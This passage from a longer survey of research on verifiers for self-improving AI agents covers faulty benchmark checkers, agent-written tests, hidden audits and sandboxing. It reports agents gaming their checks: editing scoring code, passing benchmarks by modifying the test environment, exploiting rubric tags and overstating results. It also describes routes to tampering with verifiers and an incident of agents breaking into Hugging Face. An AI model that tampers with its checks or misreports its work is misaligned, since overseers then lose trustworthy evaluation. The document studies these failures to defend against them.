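These tests found many faults in benchmarks already in use. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 tasks from τ²-bench and found only 89 on which the official verifier judged every constructed candidate correctly. On 33 others it rejected the empty submission but caught only about half of the near-misses. On 23 tasks the empty submission received full marks, because the right action was to leave the database unchanged and the verifier checked nothing else. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with handwritten checks, a reference patch with one block of changes removed still received full marks. The model judge of another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given the same input twice.

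Settling contradictions by hand prevents the opposite mistake of blaming the verifier for a faulty candidate. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues made candidates that were meant to be wrong by cutting reference scripts short or corrupting output files. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but 34 of those met every requirement. In some cases the missing line had only printed a message. A vote among candidates can't replace manual inspection. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tested whether agents could rebuild old software, reports a case where four candidates agreed on an answer but the reference solution gave a different one, which was correct.

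The same paper shows how much a check against a reference solution can miss. Its developers ran the reference through each verifier, which confirms agreement only on the cases they tried. In a fluid-flow task, a 134-line program received full marks without simulating anything. It calculated the exact solutions printed in the specification and set one of the required error measures to zero. Zhang and colleagues treat their gates as necessary but not sufficient, because passing them shows only that a verifier separates the candidates they built. They ran the full set of five gates only on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified.

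The number of bad candidates tested limits how low a false-accept rate *a* the developer can demonstrate. If a verifier rejects all of *n* independent bad candidates, the developer can be 95% confident that *a* is below $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly 3/*n*. Showing that *a* is below 5% therefore takes 59 candidates, 1% takes about 300, and the one in 2,000 that 100 retries would require takes about 6,000. Repeated runs of one task don't count as independent candidates. Wang and Qi's judge passed four failed runs, but all four came from the same task, so the upper limit on its false-accept rate is near 37% rather than the 20% that counting runs would give.

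Mutation testing automatically generates large numbers of bad candidates by making small random changes to good ones. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) first tested its verifier on conspicuous changes, which the verifier rejected, and then used a harder set because easy mutations can overstate reliability. In the later audit, the verifier disagreed with the expected verdict on 9 of 1,200 cases. Mutation testing is also useful for formal proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) made small changes to programs that had already passed verification. Of the 492 altered programs, 396 failed verification and 96 still passed. A change that passes may make no difference to what the program does, or it may reveal a gap in the specification.

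A high rejection rate on mutated programs does not show that a verifier is reliable if it also rejects correct programs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) therefore reports the share of tests that fail on the reference program, and excludes those tests when counting the faults a test suite finds.

### How well agents write verifiers

Most real tasks don't come with a verifier, and writing one by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues tested how well coding agents could write them. Each agent saw the task and its starting environment, but no reference solution or candidate solutions, and had to write a program that would judge later attempts. The verifiers never judged work by the agent that wrote them, which would raise further problems. The main comparison ran seven ordinary agent harnesses (Codex CLI, OpenCode, pi, Terminus 2, Hermes, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) with the same model, GLM-5.2.

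The eighth harness was Veritas, which is OpenCode with three additions: a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a searchable library of rules from fields such as law and airline operations, and nine principles for writing verifiers. The first four rows of the table give kappa against official verdicts that had passed the gates, with a missing verdict counted as wrong. On the last two benchmarks, the verifier compares two responses, and the figure is the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders.

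| Benchmark | Weakest plain harness | Strongest plain harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (58 tasks) | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (138 tasks) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (33 tasks) | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (39 tasks) | −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| LLMBar (75 pairs) | 76% | 93% | 92% |
| JudgeBench (51 pairs) | 61% | 98% | 98% |

Verifier quality varied greatly between harnesses, even with the same model, partly because some agents never delivered a working verifier. On Terminal-Bench, pi's verifiers had the highest kappa of any harness on the candidates they judged, 0.67, but 67 of 189 candidates received no verdict, which reduced the overall kappa to 0.05.

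Veritas's lead over the best plain harness is less certain. Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and two runs of Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, more than Veritas's lead there. With GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GLM-5.2, Codex CLI outscored Veritas on all three execution-scored benchmarks they could compare. They also designed the additions using tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench, so the results on the other two execution-scored benchmarks are a fairer test.

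One task from TB-Science, a scientific computing benchmark, shows what the additions can do. The agent under test has to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. Plain OpenCode's verifier checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder program that always returned the center. Veritas's verifier simulated damage at three known points and rejected the placeholder.

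When the agents did deliver a verifier, it was usually too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected the empty submission on 97% of tasks and 89% of the other wrong candidates, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In one task, verifiers written by two other harnesses required an exact answer that the harnesses had guessed wrong, so they rejected the only correct candidate. More information could make verifiers even stricter. Without the nine writing principles, Veritas's kappa on τ²-bench dropped from 0.79 to 0.25, because the agent used the extra rules to add checks that correct work failed.

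Strictness didn't make these verifiers safe. If 100 of 1,000 proposed changes were good and the same rates applied, about 45 good changes and up to 99 bad ones would pass. Most of the candidates were artificial, so attempts by real agents may be harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried their generated verifiers inside a self-improvement loop.

Many false rejects are easy to find. *VerifierBench* (2026), another study of generated verifiers, found that between 88% and 96% of false rejects came from verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task. Running one known-good solution would expose such a verifier. Lenient verifiers are harder to detect because someone first has to think of a bad candidate that the verifier would accept. The official verifiers that Zhang and colleagues audited erred mostly by being too lenient. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the suspected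 faults that survived review made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

### A judge that ignored its input

A model judge can also return plausible scores without using the information it is supposed to assess. Wang and Qi found this at their company, Uniphore, on a platform that revises customers' AI agents using records of the agents' past work. Before the platform trains a model, a judge scores the diversity of the training examples from 0 to 1. The judge is instructed to give higher scores to sets with a wide range of starting tasks and lower scores to sets dominated by a few.

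Wang and Qi tested the judge on sets of examples drawn from three starting tasks, with the most common task supplying between 33% and 83% of the examples. The judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, the same score it gave when they removed every mention of the imbalance. With six starting tasks, the same judge's score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew. In nine of 37 configurations, the judge gave the same score regardless of imbalance, and the system never reported an error. All nine used the production judge, the smallest of three models. Because 33 of the 37 configurations used that judge, the count alone is weak evidence against that model, but both larger models responded to the imbalance on inputs where the small one didn't.

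Two small tests catch this kind of failure. The developer can remove the property the judge should assess from its input and check whether the scores change, which took Wang and Qi 40 calls. The developer should also confirm that the settings the judge relies on take effect. Three of Wang and Qi's did not. For example, the company's gateway accepted requests for a fixed output format but silently dropped that setting when it passed them on. The judge worked much better once its instructions contained a number. When Wang and Qi told it to score at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, it did so in 30 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording.

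The judge that scored 0.70 on τ²-bench was clearly better than chance, but 0.70 is a rough estimate. It comes from 80 runs on 20 airline tasks, and all 12 of the judge's mistakes were on three of those tasks. Wang and Qi put the 95% interval at 0.36 to 1.00.

Wang and Qi also tested whether a weaker verifier leads a loop to choose worse changes. They took eight versions of an agent's instructions and randomly flipped a share of the reference verdicts, lowering the verifier's strength from 1 to 0. When the verdicts were pure noise, the chosen version solved on average 6.7 percentage points fewer held-out tasks than the one chosen with accurate verdicts. The drop was in the expected direction, but the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23), and a repeat on retail tasks showed no trend. They estimate that a clear answer would take about 220 held-out tasks instead of 20.

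The experiment also had little room to show an effect, because choosing a version at random would have lost only 6.9 points on average compared with choosing by accurate verdicts. The loop averaged 60 verdicts for each version, so random mistakes largely canceled out. A real verifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same tasks, and an agent may learn to exploit them, so the harm in practice could be larger.

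Wang and Qi treat a verifier's strength as unknown again after any change to its model or settings. While the strength is unknown, their platform requires human approval for each change to an agent. It also requires approval whenever it hasn't kept the agent's old version to restore.

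## Who may write the verifier

In the Veritas study, no verifier judged the agent that had written it. Self-improving loops often lack this separation because an agent that rewrites a program every few minutes needs tests updated at the same pace, and it is easiest to have the agent write them. But a verifier is not independent if the agent it tests wrote it and can rewrite it.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters who writes the verifier. The strictest view is that an agent must not control the only check on its own work. A more permissive view allows agent-written verifiers to change during a run, as long as each new version is tested against a fixed set of trusted labels. Some recent systems go further and are designed to improve without any external feedback, such as labels or benchmark scores.

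### Agents that test their own game players

The most direct evidence for the strict view comes from Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. They had language models write programs that play Atari games. Each run began with a weak playing program, called a policy, and a few tests for it. In each of ten rounds, the model read its current code and the results of its own tests, then submitted a new policy and new tests. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, a test might check that the paddle moves left when the ball is on the left.

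The model's tests gave each policy a self-score between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues separately measured how well the policy played in 30 complete games that the model never saw. These games also behaved a little differently, for example by sometimes repeating the player's last action.

Without any protection, all 35 pairings of seven models with five games ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but in 15 of them the final policy played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5 gave its Seaquest policy a perfect 1.00, and that policy scored 0 in the hidden games, where random play averages 68. Six of the 15 were Pong pairs that did only slightly worse than random. Their policies lost every point and ended on the lowest possible score of −21, while random play scores −20.7.

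This can happen without the models cheating. Some never found a policy that worked, and their tests checked things that even a useless policy gets right. Others found a good policy but later replaced it with a flawed one and wrote new tests that shared its mistake. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's Breakout policy reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on the model's own tests stayed near 100%.

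Part of the gap may come from missing information rather than self-interest. The models couldn't observe how the hidden games differed, and a human tester with the same information might have missed the differences too. Missing information probably doesn't explain policies that lose every point at Pong, though.

### A limit on judging from the agent's own evidence

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any acceptance rule that uses only what the agent can see, such as its self-score and logs. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of this evidence for candidates that are no worse than the incumbent, and $P_-$ the distribution for candidates that are worse. Then the false-accept rate *a* and the false-reject rate *r* satisfy

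$$a+r\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-).$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when good and bad candidates produce the same evidence equally often, and 1 when the evidence always distinguishes them. The bound follows because acceptance is one such event. The rule accepts good candidates with probability 1 − *r* and bad ones with probability *a*, so (1 − *r*) − *a* can't be larger than TV.

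Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes all the agent's tests, which 98% of good candidates and 90% of bad ones do. TV is then 0.08, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.92, however the verifier uses the test result. Accepting every candidate that passes reaches this minimum, with *a* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.02. Rejecting every candidate lowers *a* to 0 but raises *r* to 1.

If an agent's own tests separate good candidates from bad ones well, TV is large and the bound allows both errors to be small. Guo and colleagues point out that an additional signal helps only as far as it makes good and bad candidates easier to tell apart, so a check doesn't help merely because it comes from outside the agent.

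### What a hidden audit adds

Their remedy is SEAL, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its tests and can use them for debugging, but a hidden audit decides what to accept. SEAL plays the candidate and the incumbent on a fixed set of game instances that the agent never sees and that are separate from the 30 games used for the final measurement. If the incumbent scores *b* on the audit and the candidate scores *c*, SEAL accepts the candidate when

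$$c\ \ge\ b-\max(\delta_{\min},\,\rho\,|b|).$$

The constants $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how large a drop the rule tolerates. If $\rho$ were 10% and $\delta_{\min}$ negligible, a candidate scoring 12.6 could replace an incumbent scoring 14. The rule rejects only clearly worse candidates, which allows for some noise in the audit. After a rejection, SEAL keeps the old policy and tests. The agent receives only a pass or fail result.

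On Breakout, Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with four alternatives. One let the agent make its tests stricter but never weaker. Another required each candidate to beat a trivial policy. A third used the agent's own tests as the gate and restored the old policy and tests after a failure. The fourth used SEAL's audit but showed the agent the audit scores after a rejection. The table gives the average hidden score over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human 30.5.

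| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Must beat trivial policy | Own tests with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
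| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Both restrictions on the tests did worse than no protection for four of the six models. This makes sense because an agent can keep tightening tests that measure the wrong thing, and a replacement can easily beat a trivial policy even after losing most of what the incumbent could do.

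Showing the agent the audit scores lowered the average from 21.5 to 15.4. An agent that sees the scores can start fitting the audit instead of playing better. However, much of the drop in the average comes from Doubao, whose three SEAL runs spanned 52 points. Without Doubao, the average falls from 18.8 to 15.9.

A more serious weakness of the table is that the conditions didn't all get the same number of candidates. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller Breakout comparison with four models and equal numbers of candidates. The average hidden score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with rollback on the agent's own tests and 15.4 with SEAL. Rollback alone therefore gave 6.2 of the 7.7 points that SEAL gained, or about 80%. The hidden audit scored 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than rollback for three models and 0.2 points lower for the fourth.

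The best policies found during the runs were about equally good in all three conditions. Without rollback, the models lost an average of 6.9 points from their peak by the end of the run, while with either kind of rollback they lost about half a point. The main danger here was overwriting a good policy, and even a gate that the agent wrote itself mostly prevented this.

There are too few runs to tell how much rollback on self-written tests usually helps, so it would be rash to conclude that the agent's own tests are nearly good enough. In the larger table, the same rollback rule did worse than no protection for three of the five models that finished. With that rule, GPT-5.5 ended at 7.2 in the larger table and 19.9 in the smaller comparison. SEAL beat no protection for every model in both comparisons. On three other games, it did better in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two where both policies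 lost every point at Pong, and did slightly worse in one.

A hidden audit can also lead the loop to accept a worse policy. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted a second policy because it raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, although the hidden score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected the next 19 candidates, all of which scored far lower on the audit, so performance stopped falling but never returned to its best.

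All of these tasks were Atari games, in which the agent has to discover by trial what good play looks like. An agent that writes a function for merging intervals can read the specification, so its tests would probably be a more accurate measure of correctness. But if the agent misreads the specification, its tests could contain the same mistake.

### Evaluators that evolve under an anchor

Using a model judge as the fixed outside check creates a different problem, because the agent may learn to satisfy it completely. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a loop that wrote scientific papers with one fixed model reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

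Their system takes its name from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each version in the archive is a workspace that contains agents for the task, evaluators that judge their output, and a meta-agent that can edit all of them. The evaluators change in a controlled way:

1. The search freezes one evaluator, which judges every agent until the next checkpoint. Meanwhile the meta-agent produces challengers.
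2. At the checkpoint, the system scores the current evaluator and its challengers on the anchor. For reviewers of scientific papers, this is a set of papers with known accept or reject decisions.
3. The evaluator with the best anchor score takes over, and a tie keeps the current one.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the papers or patches themselves, so the new evaluator can judge them when the search returns to those agents.

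The anchor score is a deliberately low estimate of an evaluator's true accuracy, which prevents a poor evaluator from being selected after a lucky start. It is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, where *S* and *F* are the numbers of anchor items the evaluator has judged correctly and incorrectly. A challenger with 9 correct out of 10 scores about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 scores higher, at about 0.73, despite its lower raw accuracy.

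If step 4 didn't erase the old scores, the ranking of agents would mix two standards. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. Judging old work again costs money, so the gap between checkpoints doubles each time. With a budget of *B* evaluations, this schedule requires redoing at most 2*B* old scores in total.

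If the system compares evaluators on the full anchor, a new evaluator can replace the current one only by scoring higher on it, but this doesn't guarantee better judgments of work unlike the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits them to what its labels measure. In a blog post about an earlier version of the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues call the anchor the floor and write that the selection rule must keep using ground truth to stop the system from diverging.

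### Did the evolving reviewers help?

The same post explains why a reviewer might help even in coding, where tests already exist. Testing a coder means running the whole agent on a task, while a reviewer may need only a single query to judge a finished patch. On Polyglot, the Red Queen machine's best coder passed 71.7% of held-out tasks, compared with 69.9% for a version of the Huxley-Gödel search with fixed evaluators. The Red Queen machine used fewer tokens to find its coder, but the difference in score is only three tasks out of 166.

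The main coding result comes from DeepSWE, with GPT-6 Astra as the model. The benchmark's tests still judged the coder, and an evolving reviewer supplied a second signal. With the model at its low reasoning setting, the best coder from this search passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from the fixed-evaluator search and 68.8% for the model in a standard harness. But the held-out set contains only 28 tasks, so the best coders from the two searches differ by just two tasks (23 against 21), and each search was run only once.

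The reviewers probably don't explain even that difference. The search replaced its reviewer 11 times, and the winning coder appeared after the third replacement. Each of those three replacements raised the anchor score. Yet every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and about the same share of those that passed. Iacob and colleagues write that this gave the search "almost no signal". The final reviewer, introduced after the winning coder had appeared, accepted only 21% of failing patches but also rejected 65% of passing ones.

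Chance could account for two tasks. Edits to shared code may also have helped, since 83% of accepted code changes affected code that both roles use or changed both roles. The anchor was imperfect too, because it consisted of patches labeled by DeepSWE's own tests, which the Veritas audit had found too lenient on many tasks.

The evidence for evolving evaluators is stronger for tasks without tests. In paper-reviewing experiments, the fixed reviewer judged 78% of anchor papers correctly, while the reviewer from a run that replaced its reviewers judged 91% correctly. In proof grading, the full system's grader agreed with human grades on 67% of 548 proofs, compared with 56% when the system never replaced its evaluator, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

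Iacob and colleagues also used replacements to correct a known bias toward machine-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. After each replacement, the Red Queen machine collects the machine-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted roughly 30% of both kinds, but it was less accurate on human-written papers than the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search, at 80% against 88%.

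Writers that evolved with these reviewers, using about as much search as the baseline, also did better with a panel of four model reviewers. The panel accepted 38.8% of their papers, compared with 21.8% of the baseline's. One panel member came from the Red Queen machine, but the other three also preferred its writers. No human expert read any of the papers, so nobody knows whether its writers produced better science. The correction for bias assumes that the machine-written papers deserved rejection, which no human expert checked either.

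### A metric built from ten labeled examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an anchor of only ten examples, five good and five bad. Their system, Double Ratchet, alternates between two loops. One improves written guidance for a model that writes programs, database queries or business reports. The other improves the metric that grades the model's practice attempts.

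The metric is a short logical combination of detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault. For programming tasks, one run arrived at a metric that fails a program if it contradicts the task description, crashes, or prints its answer instead of returning it. The loop chooses the combination *e* with the highest value of

$$S(e)=A_{\text{anchor}}(e)\cdot A_{\text{consensus}}(e)^{w}-\lambda\,C(e).$$

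Here $A_{\text{anchor}}$ is the metric's agreement with the ten labels, and $A_{\text{consensus}}$ is its agreement with the majority of detectors on a larger set of unlabeled outputs. *C* is the length of the expression, and *w* and *λ* are constants. A metric that fails everything agrees with only five of the ten labels, so it scores badly. One that memorizes the ten examples is likely to disagree with the consensus on other outputs. The loop also discards any metric that gives every output the same verdict. Neither loop uses the separate test set on which the final results are measured.

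Zhang and colleagues compared this with training on the true answers or, for reports, on the best available scoring rubric. Double Ratchet's improvement was 106% as large for programs, 110% for database queries and 88% for reports. Ten labels therefore seem to have produced almost as much improvement as a full set of answers would.

The ablation makes that conclusion doubtful. When the rules that tie the metric to the ten labels were removed, the report metric collapsed in all three runs, passing between 94% and 100% of what it graded, but the guidance still improved about as much as before. For database queries, even the metric tied to the labels agreed with the true verdict only half the time. Practice and concrete error messages seem to have produced most of the improvement, regardless of the metric's quality. The rules protected the metric itself, which would matter a great deal if a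 team later used it to decide which changes to accept.

The loop also exploited the rubric used to score the reports, which rewarded tags that link a figure to its evidence. The evolved guidance led the model to write the tags without the figures, and about 30% of the tags had no number beside them. The rubric score rose by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a stronger model outside both loops preferred the original reports in 88% of the pairs it decided.

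Zhang and colleagues added a detector for tags without a nearby number and rewrote the feedback hints. The share of empty tags fell to about 1%, and the rubric score still rose. The outside judge, which had exposed the faulty reports, still preferred the original reports to the repaired ones. Its written reasons showed that it treated the required tags as formatting errors. Once its instructions explained the tags, it preferred the repaired reports in 77% of decided pairs, compared with 52% for the faulty ones.

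### Doing without labels

Ten labels are easy to collect, but an agent working on a new task may have none. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, study this case with one model in two roles. An Actor does the task, and an Evaluator inspects the result with tools. For a budget workbook, for example, the first Evaluator checked only that the right labels and headers were present, while a later version read the expense and revenue cells.

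Each task has three rounds of two attempts. Between rounds, the system can propose changes to the instructions and procedures of the Actor or the Evaluator. A fixed reviewer compares the old and new Evaluators' reports on the same outputs, and the new Evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers its reports in both orders of presentation. The Evaluator then selects the best output so far. To be kept, a new Actor must have produced that output itself, so it gets no credit when a better Evaluator identifies an earlier successful output.

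Lin and colleagues tested this on AutomationBench, which has 600 office workflow tasks, and on 97 banking tasks in which an agent has to follow policy. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for every role. They also ran the Huxley-Gödel search twice, once using only what the agent could observe and once using the benchmark's scores. The table shows the share of tasks passed, averaged over three runs.

| Method | AutomationBench | Banking |
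|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the first Evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Verify by Doing with a fixed Evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Huxley-Gödel search without benchmark scores | 31.8% | 41.2% |
| Huxley-Gödel search with benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Verify by Doing outperformed every other method Lin and colleagues tried that did not use benchmark scores. On AutomationBench, it scored 14.7 points higher than a single attempt, but making six attempts and choosing one was enough to gain 8.9 of those points. Letting the Evaluator evolve added 1.6 points on AutomationBench and 2.4 on banking, about as much as results varied between runs. Inspecting the outputs with tools added slightly more, 2.7 and 3.5 points respectively.

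The last two rows show how much the agents lose without this feedback. With access to benchmark scores, the Huxley-Gödel search gained another 10.8 points on AutomationBench and 15.2 on banking. An ordinary outside check would provide less, because this search used the same scores that later graded it. Still, the gains show that the agents could find many more correct results than they could recognize on their own.

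The claim "without external feedback" is also narrower than it sounds. The Evaluator can inspect the real state of a workbook or an application, and the agent can't change the reviewer's instructions or the acceptance rules. More importantly, both roles start from scratch with each task, so a mistaken Evaluator can spoil one result but can't affect later ones. The study is therefore only weak evidence for a self-improving loop whose accepted edits accumulate over months.

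*Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UCoE, which is designed for tasks without an answer key and carries changes over from one task to the next. UCoE makes its own test cases by damaging one property of a response, for example by removing required content or adding an unsupported claim, so the original should be the better of the two. It then tests candidate verifiers, small programs that combine several criteria, on many pairs of original and damaged responses.

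UCoE selects the verifier whose worst category is best. If $p_j$ is the share of pairs of type *j* that a verifier judges correctly, it maximizes

$$\frac14\,\min_j\,(2p_j-1).$$

Suppose one verifier correctly judges 98% of omissions, 95% of irrelevant passages and 55% of unsupported claims, while another scores 80%, 78% and 76%. The first has the higher average, but UCoE selects the second, because the first is close to guessing on unsupported claims and a loop that used it could accept many of them. A later verifier must do better on the same kinds of pairs before it can replace the current one. The pairs work much like an anchor, except that nobody had to label them by hand.

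On six open-ended benchmarks, UCoE's responses beat direct answers from the same model 59.0% of the time with a small model and 57.2% with a larger one. On three benchmarks with checkable answers, the average score rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to repairing the current response, with smaller contributions from evolving the verifier and keeping lessons for later tasks. They also caution that success on artificial damage carries over only if the damage resembles the agent's real mistakes.

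### When the score points the wrong way

In autonomous runs of Ganesan's Infinity Machine, an agent wrote the verifier and three machine checks tested it, but one score still rewarded changes in the wrong direction.

Such an error can do more harm than a noisy score, because the loop selects for the opposite of what the developer wants. Suppose a verifier for sorting routines returns the running time in seconds, and the loop keeps the candidate with the highest value. Every round favors a slower routine. The score may be repeatable and may distinguish candidates well, so checks for those qualities would not catch the error. Running the verifier on a routine known to be fast and one known to be slow would expose it, provided someone other than the verifier's author decides which should win.

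## Keeping the verifier out of the agent's reach

A well-tested verifier that someone else wrote is still not independent if the agent can interfere with it. SEAL's hidden audit, for example, would have meant nothing if the agents that wrote game players could have edited the file with the audit scores. An agent can get at a verifier in three ways:

- It can change the verifier's files, such as the tests or the program that adds up the results.
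- It can read the hidden cases and write code that works only on those.
- It can influence the verifier's run if the candidate and the verifier share an environment.

An agent can undermine its verifier without intending to. If it is trying to make all the tests pass, it may conclude that a failing test is wrong and edit it.

### What each defence stops, and what it costs

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured two of these problems separately. Their agents worked on three small machine-learning programs, one each for predicting credit risk, recognizing images and classifying sentences as positive or negative. The workspace contained the test data and the scoring script. A scripted attacker tried to change the score and to read the test data under four levels of protection, with 240 attempts at each.

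| Protection | Attack on the scoring script | Attack on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Score comes from an untouched outside copy of the script | Always failed | Always succeeded |
| No access to test data during training | Always succeeded | Always failed |
| Both | Always failed | Always failed |

Each defence stopped one attack and did nothing about the other, so a developer needs both. The 240 attempts all repeated the same script, so they are weak evidence about cleverer attacks. The block on test data worked inside the program that the agent was editing, so it could miss test data being read by a second program that the first one started. Access rules that the operating system enforces would cover both programs.

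Atinafu and Cohen also let two language models improve the programs without a script. The models edited the scoring code in half of the runs and never opened the test data. That fraction is hard to interpret because it counts any edit to the scoring code, whatever the reason. The study also used two agent designs equally often, so one design may have edited the scoring code in every run and the other in none. Both models were far weaker than current coding agents.

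In these runs, scoring from an outside copy added about 25% to 31% to the running time, while blocking the test data added only a few percent. Protecting the verifier's files also makes more work for people, who must fix any real fault in them because the agent no longer can. In ordinary software work, tests sit next to the code and new features need new tests, so a team can't lock them all. Spotify gives its agents a single command that starts the checks, without telling them what the checks are, and handles code publishing outside the agent. But the agents can still edit the tests like the rest of the codebase, which is partly why Spotify also needs its model judge. A team could lock a core set of tests and let the agent add others.

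The surest way to hide test cases from the agent is to keep them off its machine. If copies exist online, the developer also has to cut the network connection, which stops the agent from looking up documentation or installing packages. Hiding cases also leaves the agent fewer to learn from. If a developer hides 200 of 500 cases, the agent has 300 for debugging.

A shared environment is easier to overlook. A Python test usually imports the candidate's code and calls it, so the candidate runs inside the test program with the same permissions. This can distort results even without any attempt to cheat, for instance when a candidate leaves a background process running that slows down the next candidate's speed test. In their paper on Veritas, Zhang and colleagues cite a program that got full marks on Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without solving a single task. All three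 benchmarks ran their tests in an environment that the submission could modify, and they accepted the tests' output without checking it.

The defence is to run each candidate in a fresh environment, apart from the verifier. If starting the environment and building the program takes 90 seconds, 1,000 candidates need another 25 hours of computing. A developer can save most of that time by screening candidates in a reused environment and building a fresh one only for those that pass. If a tenth pass, the extra time falls to 2.5 hours. An earlier candidate could still disturb the screening, but it couldn't affect the final score of a later one that passed.

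### One patch from submission to score

A developer can combine these defences in six steps:

1. List everything whose change would alter a grade. Besides the tests, this includes the program that runs them, the libraries they use, the clock that times the candidate, the logs and the stored scores. Stored scores belong on the list because they determine which version becomes the next parent.
2. Put all of it under an account that the agent cannot write to.
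3. Name the paths that the agent may edit, refuse any patch that touches other paths, and compare the protected files with the originals byte for byte. A list of permitted paths is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it is easy to forget a settings file that the test program loads automatically.
4. Score each candidate in a fresh environment with fixed library versions.
5. Rebuild the candidate from its source code, so that nothing the agent compiled or saved earlier can affect the result.
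6. Record the results on the verifier's side, and never copy them from the agent's report.

Suppose an agent rewrites the interval-merging function in C to make it faster. It tries the new version on five example lists in its own workspace, then reports that all tests pass and that the function is 12 times faster.

The control program takes only the text of the agent's changes, as a patch, and leaves behind the rest of the workspace, including the compiled program. The patch changes the function, adds a C file and raises a time limit in the test settings, because one test kept timing out while the agent was working. The settings file isn't on the list of permitted paths, so the control program rejects the patch and reports the file. The agent removes that change and resubmits the patch.

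This time the control program starts a new container, an isolated environment created from a saved image. It applies the patch to a clean copy of the code, confirms that the protected files haven't changed and compiles the C file. The function then runs in the container under an account with few rights. The verifier runs entirely outside the container. It sends in one list of intervals at a time and checks that the merged list it receives meets the three conditions.

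The function needs each hidden list as input to merge it. But the container has no network connection, and the control program deletes the container afterwards, so the function has no direct way to pass the lists back to the agent. Error messages could still leak them, which is one reason to consider how much of a verdict to reveal.

The merged lists are correct in all 1,000 cases, but the verifier finds that the function is only 3 times faster, not 12. The agent got the higher figure because the new code caches earlier answers and the agent had timed it repeatedly on the same five lists. The verifier stores a pass and a speed-up of 3, along with the exact versions of the patch and the verifier. The agent may have believed its own figure, but the loop never uses it. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to agents that act on a database. An agent can write that it canceled a booking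 when it didn't, so the state of the database counts for more than the transcript.

All of this depends on the container, and a strong enough agent may escape it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which outside evaluators wrote after six days at OpenAI, the agents seem to have acted mainly out of interest in how the test scored them. This was a single incident, and most coding agents are much worse at breaking into systems. Still, a developer who hides a scorer from a very capable agent shouldn't assume that the agent will look for it only in the workspace.

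### The Infinity Machine's kernel and genome

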